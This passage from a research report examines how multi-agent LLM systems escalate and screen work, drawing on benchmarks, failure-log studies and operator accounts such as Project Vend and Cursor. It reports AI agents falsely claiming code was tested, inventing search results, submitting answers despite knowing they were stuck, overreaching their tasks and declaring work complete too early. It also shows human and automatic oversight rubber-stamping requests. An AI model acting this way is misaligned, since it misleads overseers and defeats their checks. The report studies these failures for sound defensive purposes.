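Another simulation shows why confident mistakes are damaging. Shaikh gave 30% of the junior's wrong answers the signals that normally accompany right ones. The junior needed help as often as before, but the share of tasks it handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

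Shaikh then tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters (the junior) and 7 billion (the senior). Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed over a task as soon as its estimate fell below 50%, it sent the senior 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. If the junior had handed over the same share at random, the pair would have solved about 69%, so using the signals raised the share solved by five or six percentage points.

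Stopping early also reduced token use. The pair generated 2% fewer tokens than the junior alone, while letting the junior finish every answer before deciding took 41% more to reach similar accuracy. This count weights both models' tokens equally, although the senior's cost more to produce.

Both models failed on 43 tasks, compared with about 18 expected if their failures had been independent. Escalating those 43 tasks would have achieved nothing, which is another disadvantage of using similar models at neighbouring levels.

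The programming test was narrow, with one pair of small models, one set of tasks and one random seed. It also used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the optimal-stopping rule. Escalations fell only in the simulation. The programming test does show how such a fall could happen, because for a stretch partway through, the signals for wrong programs looked as good as those for right ones, and briefly better.

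### Escalating by confidence or by type of problem

In the older version of AG2's escalation pattern, the first agent rates its own confidence, and the software hands the request to the next tier if the rating is below 7. The rule doesn't account for how serious an error would be, and an agent that is confident but wrong never triggers it.

The newer version relies on scope. The first agent is instructed to answer simple questions, such as those about opening hours, and to pass on every technical diagnosis or billing dispute. A programmer who still wants a confidence threshold has to add one. Scope rules work even when an agent is overconfident, provided it recognises the type of question. However, they also send up easy questions on restricted topics. In AG2's example, a question about a noisy refrigerator goes to the senior agent because it contains the word "compressor". The senior agent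 is instructed to answer every question confidently, so the user may never learn of any remaining doubt.

*LEASH* (2026) lets a weak agent operating a computer hand over to a strong one, and sets a target for the share of tasks to escalate. If the target is 28% and an initial check sends 10% of tasks straight to the strong agent, the check during the work has to escalate 20% of the rest. Only the ranking of the uncertainty scores matters, so scores that are all too optimistic by the same amount do no harm. But the designer can't learn from the ranking how many tasks need help.

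*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial-analysis system that routes problems by type. Critics, which run on a different company's models from the agents they check, can reject work that doesn't meet criteria set in advance. Rejected work goes back to the team that produced it, and the level above receives only the approved version. The system escalates to the user after repeated failures or when the critics can't resolve a disagreement. It escalates policy breaches immediately, so no team can decide that a breach is minor.

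In 522 sessions with real users, the results were:

| Stage | Sessions reaching it | Sessions resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 |
| Critics of code and charts | 392 | 344 |
| Critic of the final output | 48 | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | |

The reported success rate of 92.1% includes the 130 sessions that needed no correction. Of the 392 sessions in which a critic intervened, 89.5% ended without the user rejecting the result, though a user can accept a wrong result without noticing. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not measure how often critics rejected sound work, so some of the errors they count as caught may have been sound work. Retries accounted for 38.6% of the computing charges in those 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The results don't report policy breaches separately, so they don't show how well the direct route to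 the user worked.

A smaller comparison shows the weakness of relying on confidence. A single agent found a $40 discrepancy between invoices and recorded expenses in 6 of 10 trials, and the team found it in 18 of 20. The single agent expressed high confidence in all 10 of its trials, so a confidence threshold would have caught none of its four failures.

Settling failures at the lowest level also hides useful information. In 109 sessions, the work needed at least six extra attempts, but the level above could not tell the result from one that passed immediately. Adding the number of attempts to the report would take only a few words.

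### Scoring silence and needless questions together

A fair test of escalation has to count needless questions as well as silence. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction, and most came to light only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about one of the gaps. On the database tasks, with three attempts at each, the results were:

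| Model | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with no gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% | 91% |

On the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36% of the gaps or solved more than 9% of the tasks. The models' questions were too few, and roughly half of them were irrelevant.

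Noticing a problem and raising it also turned out to be separate skills. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A coordinator that received only the answer would have had no sign that Claude had been stuck.

Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps resolved (recall) and the share of relevant questions (precision) into one score, Ask-F1:

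2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%. But Ask-F1 doesn't account for how harmful an unresolved gap is compared with asking a question. Suppose a task has four gaps, with a penalty of 100 points for each unresolved gap and 5 for each question. An agent with 90% recall and 30% precision asks about 12 questions and has a total penalty of about 100. An agent with 45% recall and 45% precision asks four questions and has a total penalty of about 240, yet both agents have an Ask-F1 of 45%. A designer should therefore look at recall and precision separately.

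Training can improve both. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. A narrow job also seems to make it easier to decide when to escalate. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for a customer-service agent's decisions to hand over a case, though the tests were synthetic.

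The timing of escalation matters as well as the number of questions an agent asks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes escalating too late, when an agent keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it is blocked, from escalating too early, when it hands over a fault it could have repaired.

### When approval becomes automatic

Escalating achieves little if the recipient approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

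In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

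Inattention changes when it is worth asking. If the person catches only a share c of the errors, the rule becomes

(1 − p) × c × cost of an error > cost of asking.

With costs of 100 and 5, the threshold falls quickly:

| Share of errors the person catches | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 17% | 71% |
| 13.6% | 63% |
| 5% | Never worth asking |

Each needless request interrupts the person and may also make them less attentive to the next one. A subordinate that escalates trivial matters can therefore cause the person to miss a later warning.

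An automatic check reduces the number of requests but makes errors. The fast first stage of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a figure based on only 52 dangerous actions. The software prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single mistaken block usually leads to just one retry.

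Fewer requests don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant, which took seven actions that went beyond its task. Those who decided on every action received 18 requests and approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Others first set rules for which types of action to allow, refuse or ask about. They received about 11 requests on average but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

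Part of that gap is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "refuse" never received the request. But even counting those refusals, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead under the rules. Most people had chosen "ask", which only postponed the decision. Some of the overreach was harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

People do examine some requests closely. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan describes what will happen, while many permission requests show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to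 judge.

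## Records of failed runs and reports from operators

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the fault and often wrote the messages too. Logs of failed runs show which errors arise on their own and how the agents respond. Some companies that run teams of agents have also described what they changed when a coordinator became a problem.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to classify such failures. The work began with seven popular systems, more than 200 tasks and six human annotators. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification.

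Verification failures made up 23.5% of all failures in the final set of 1,642 logs. This category covers coordinators that accept false reports, but also agents that stop work too early, so the figure doesn't measure how often coordinators miss false reports. Cemri and colleagues also warned that adding a verifier is no "silver bullet".

MAST describes failures in systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these with failures among agents that keep private information and work for different people. Three of MAST's failures, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent has its own context, but some new failures do.

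### Evidence that the agents did not use

A MAST label describes a failure's symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) also looked for where each error began and whether anything in the log could have exposed it. The paper examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Fifty-nine came from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of specialists for each question, and 29 came from Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The other seven came from the MAST logs.

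For each run, a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude model read the whole log and filled in a form with 38 fields. The form centred on the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. Claude also recorded whether anything in the log contradicted that error before the run failed, whether an agent noticed, and what the agents did next.

The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, an agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, an agent invented something, such as the result of a search it had never done. An agent misread or dropped part of its input in only 11% of runs.

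In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents treated it as follows:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the 68 runs. In the one run missing from the table, probably no agent saw the evidence. In one of the 19 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

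In these cases, the evidence had usually reached an agent, so passing on more of it would not have been enough. This problem differs from the one in the relay experiments, where information was lost.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that made the error or its coordinator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in nine, and from another agent in only three. In 14 further runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but no agent followed it up.

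The agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. For example, Magentic-One's coordinator keeps a progress ledger that helps it notice when the team is repeating itself. It would then choose a different next action but keep the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form. In the backup example, a coordinator would make the same mistake if it noticed that a trial restore kept failing and tried a different machine each time, still assuming that the file was complete.

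However, the method almost guarantees that no response to an error will appear to have worked. Wang and colleagues chose errors whose effects reached the final failure, which excludes any error that the agents had fully removed. Their data does contain signs of successful repairs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the person had. In most of the 11, the agents had repaired the mistake that the person marked, and a different error then caused the failure.

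The 88% figure also depends on the choice of failed runs, which can show how screening goes wrong but not how often it succeeds. Suppose that in 932 other runs the agents had used the contradicting evidence and repaired the error. Those runs would have succeeded, so the sample would have excluded them. The figure would still be 88%, even though the agents had ignored the evidence in only 60 of 1,000 runs, or 6%.

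The two main systems failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Log contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Something flagged a deviation | 41% | 25% |
| Error began with an invention | 7% | 39% |
| Median number of steps from error to failure | 18 | 5 |

Magentic-One's progress ledger helps explain its higher rate of flags. But the ledger detects repetition, so it won't catch a false report that lets the work move forward without any. CaptainAgent's fabrications were of this kind, and its teams usually accepted and reported them within a few steps.

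### An example accepted as a test result

Wang and colleagues also analyse a run from the MAST logs in which a coordinator accepted a false report, as an illustration separate from the statistics. In the system, HyperAgent, a planner directs three subordinates: a navigator that finds code, an editor that changes it and an executor that runs it. The system's task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, where using one kind of slider stopped the other controls in a window from responding.

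The run ended like this:

1. After the team had changed the code, the executor wrote a test script and ran it.
2. The script opened a window and waited for someone to use the controls. Its only output was a routine message about fonts.
3. The executor noted that a person would have to operate the chart by hand. Its report nevertheless listed the steps of such a test and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". The last line read: "The above output is just an example".
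4. The planner thanked the executor for "running the test and providing the results", stated that the solution "has been tested", and ended the task.

The subordinate disclosed the problem only in the last line of its report, which contradicted the rest. The planner could have caught the contradiction from the report alone, but it missed it. The planner's own message was more misleading than the report because it left out that last line. A user who read only that the solution "has been tested" would have had no reason to ask for a test.

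The repair may have been correct, but that would not make the claim about the test true. A benchmark that scores only the finished code would not detect a false claim about the test.

MAST's annotators gave this run two labels, one for disobeying a role and one for withholding information. According to Wang and colleagues, both describe what the navigator and executor did. Neither label covers the planner's acceptance of the report, so counting labels could miss the screening failure.

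They suggest that every claim that something "has been tested" come with a record of the test, which the planner reads directly. They also suggest that the software refuse to end the task until every required check has run. This refusal helps even if the planner is careless, provided the software can distinguish a real test from a script that merely opened a window.

### Answers that no agent wrote

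Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs ended in the same odd way. The coordinator regularly asked its language model to update the progress ledger, and the model provider's content filter rejected one of these requests. The error stopped the coordinator. The software running the experiment then printed a line labelled as the final answer, although no agent had produced one.

They counted these cases by searching the text of all 184 runs in the collection that supplied the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent logs. They found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the software still gave an answer after the crash. A simple program did the search, so this result does not depend on Claude's reading of the logs.

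The people who first labelled the collection named one responsible agent for each failure. In the 25 runs with a substitute answer, they blamed the coordinator four times and another agent 21 times, most often the web browser agent. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but it did not write the answer that the benchmark scored.

In a working hierarchy, a substitute answer like this would bypass every level of screening and look to the final recipient like one the coordinator had approved. Designers can easily prevent this by having the software report that the run crashed.

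The crashes also affect the other results. Of the 29 Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated, 55% ended with a substitute answer. In some of these runs, the coordinator might have used the contradicting evidence if they had continued.

### Which safeguards would have seen the error

For each run, Claude also judged which safeguards would have had the error in view and been able to act on it:

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
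|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task, its limits and what counts as success | 67% |
| A check of the agents' beliefs against files, websites or other sources | 43% |
| A rule for stopping or escalating a stalled run | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These are judgments based on logs, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place. The 74% for a separate judge is probably the most optimistic figure. It means that the judge would have had the evidence, but in 60 runs an agent already had it and did not act on it. The experiments on checking claims against records suggest that a judge with only one job would do better, but it would not catch every error it had evidence of.

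A record of sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other remedy. Most of these runs involved an invented claim, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. A program can enforce much of that rule by checking that a source exists, though it cannot always check that the source supports the claim.

Restarting from a saved copy of the agents' own work would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the restarted agents would have repeated it.

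Claude gave the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 of the runs, and the errors behind it had five different kinds of origin:

| Origin of the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision | 16 |
| An invention | 16 |
| A corrupted handoff between agents | 6 |
| A misread observation | 4 |
| A faulty brief | 2 |

A verifier in these runs would have needed to ask for the source of an invented claim. After a corrupted handoff, it would have needed to compare the task with the user's original request, because an answer can be correct but address the wrong question. A coordinator told only in general terms to verify reports may do one of these checks and omit the other.

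The three labels for verification problems also made up a larger share here than in MAST's own data, at roughly 40% of all the labels Claude gave compared with 23.5%. The two studies used different mixes of systems and different annotators, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is real.

### How far to trust the annotations

No person annotated the same runs with the same form, so the accuracy of Claude's entries is uncertain. The closest check compares the step where Claude placed the error's origin with the step that people labelled as the decisive mistake, which made failure certain. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 labelled runs. This is not strong confirmation, although the steps need not match because an error can begin well before the decisive mistake.

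Language models have done poorly at similar work. Wang and colleagues cite a set of 2,518 human-annotated runs in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several models given the same answers and definitions of failure sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause. MAST has a similar weakness, since a model labelled its 1,642 logs and the published figure for agreement between people comes from only 15 logs.

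Claude also had the advantage of hindsight. It read the entire log of a run that had gone wrong, whereas the coordinator had to judge each message without knowing how the run would end. A sentence that contradicts an error is much easier to notice when the reader is looking for errors. The coordinator may have received many other doubts that turned out not to matter.

The runs come from collections published in 2025, and current models would probably use more of the evidence. The tasks were questions and programming problems in closed test environments, and in 92 runs no action affected a system that anyone else used. Agents might behave differently before an irreversible step such as erasing a server, especially if their instructions require a check first.

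### Saving work to files instead of relaying it

Operators' reports come from systems in real use, though each company chooses what to publish and rarely compares the system with and without a change.

In its post on the Research system, Anthropic describes the subordinates as "intelligent filters", but in an appendix of tips it advises against sending everything through the lead agent. A subordinate can instead save its code, report or chart in an external store and give the lead agent a short reference to it. Anthropic recommends this because copying long results through several conversations uses a lot of tokens, and each restatement can lose information.

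Anthropic states that saving work to files improves both accuracy of transmission and performance, but it gives no measurements. The post's best-known figure, a 90.2% advantage on an internal research test, compares a team of agents with a single agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saving work to files. Much of that advantage may come from doing more work, since Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its single agents used about four times as many.

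The benefit is still plausible, because hedges were among the first details to disappear in the relay experiments. A saved file keeps the subordinate's wording, so the final recipient can find the statement that no agent opened the backup.

Saving a report to a file does not screen it, however. If the subordinate wrongly claims to have verified the backup, the file preserves that claim unchanged. The lead agent may even be less likely to notice the problem if it forwards the reference without opening the file. Saving work to files therefore reduces distortion, but the lead agent still needs an instruction to read and check whatever the decision depends on.

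Only human testers noticed that agents in early versions of the Research system consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The lead agent evidently had not corrected this. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions and reports that it helped, but again gives no figures.

Users also complained that the agents failed to find obvious information. The engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool until they started recording complete traces of the agents' work.

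### A manager that approved most requests

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives counts of a coordinator's decisions. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, it gave customers too many discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent named Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, received Claudius's reports and required its own approval for all financial decisions.

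The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it stopped only about one in nine. Some customers presumably deserved a refund, so the approval rate isn't an error rate.

After the manager arrived, the shop's concessions changed as follows:

| Type of concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
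| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Extra refunds can outweigh a drop in discounts, which on its own would have suggested that the manager was strict. On a $10 item, a 20% discount gives up $2 and a full refund gives up $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding five discounts. Anthropic published only the relative changes, which don't show whether the shop gave away less in total. It concluded that the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

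One explanation Anthropic offers is that the manager and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. In one case, a staff member proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for delivery in January. Claudius saw no problem, and the manager called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted terms. Another staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan. This is a single case, but it is what one would expect when two screeners tend to make the same mistakes.

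The manager also sometimes joined in its subordinate's mistakes. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

A fixed procedure helped more than the manager did. Anthropic told Claudius to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time of each new product before replying to a customer. The prices and waits it quoted tended to increase, but they became more realistic. The research gave Claudius new evidence, which the manager, running on the same model, mostly did not.

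The figures compare the shop before and after the manager arrived, but there was no similar shop without a manager to compare it with. During the second phase, Anthropic also introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions, and staff grew tired of pressing for deals. These changes may have caused some of the fall in discounts.

### The integrator that Cursor removed

Cursor, which makes programming software, ran hundreds of agents at once for about a week to build a web browser. The agent system went through several designs, two of which had trouble with an intermediate agent.

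Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version of Cursor's system in which a single "executor" directed all the workers. The executor had to plan, do research, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was complete. It began to pause at random, stop other agents, do the work itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many duties at once. Cursor then divided the job among planners that write no code and can hand part of their area to planners below them. Lin's account suggests that a coordinator can be overloaded by the variety of its duties as well as by the amount it has to read, though he reports no test that separates the two.

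The other troublesome agent was an "integrator", which checked the quality of finished work and resolved conflicts when several workers had changed the same code. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved and that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Cursor tried changing the integrator's instructions, then removed it.

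Cursor's system later peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour. A single integrator handling them one at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each, so it is plausible that the integrator was a bottleneck. But Cursor did not publish a comparison of the system with and without it. Lin describes the rate of errors in the code as small and steady but gives no figure.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be perfect, because one small mistake could hold up the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. It now lets some errors into the shared code, relies on other agents to fix them soon, and recommends a final round of repairs before release. That is reasonable for code, which agents can test and revert. It would be a poor rule for the backup, because no later agent can restore the invoices once the old server is gone.

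The hierarchy remained after the integrator was removed. Each worker still writes a report for the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan. The integrator had screened finished code, so its removal is little evidence of whether planners need to screen these reports or how well they screen them.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a newer system that brings back part of the integrator's job. A neutral agent steps in when changes conflict but, unlike the integrator, doesn't have to handle every piece of work.

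Cursor tested the old and new systems by asking each to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes in two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts, while the new one had fewer than 1,000. Cursor reports that it had to pause the old system early, while the new one reached 80% on the tests in four hours.

The old system was making changes at about 34 times the browser project's peak rate. If it ran without an integrator, as Lin's final design did, workers could not keep up with their own conflicts at that speed. But the test doesn't show how much the neutral agent helped, because Cursor had also built its own system for storing changes and told agents to record their design decisions in shared documents, which should prevent many conflicts.

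Cursor also tried giving one reviewer the worker's complete record, another only the finished output, and another only the project's code. None caught everything, but The Decoder reports that combining reviewers whose views were uncorrelated made the checks more reliable. It gives no figures for the improvement or for how often the reviewers rejected sound work.
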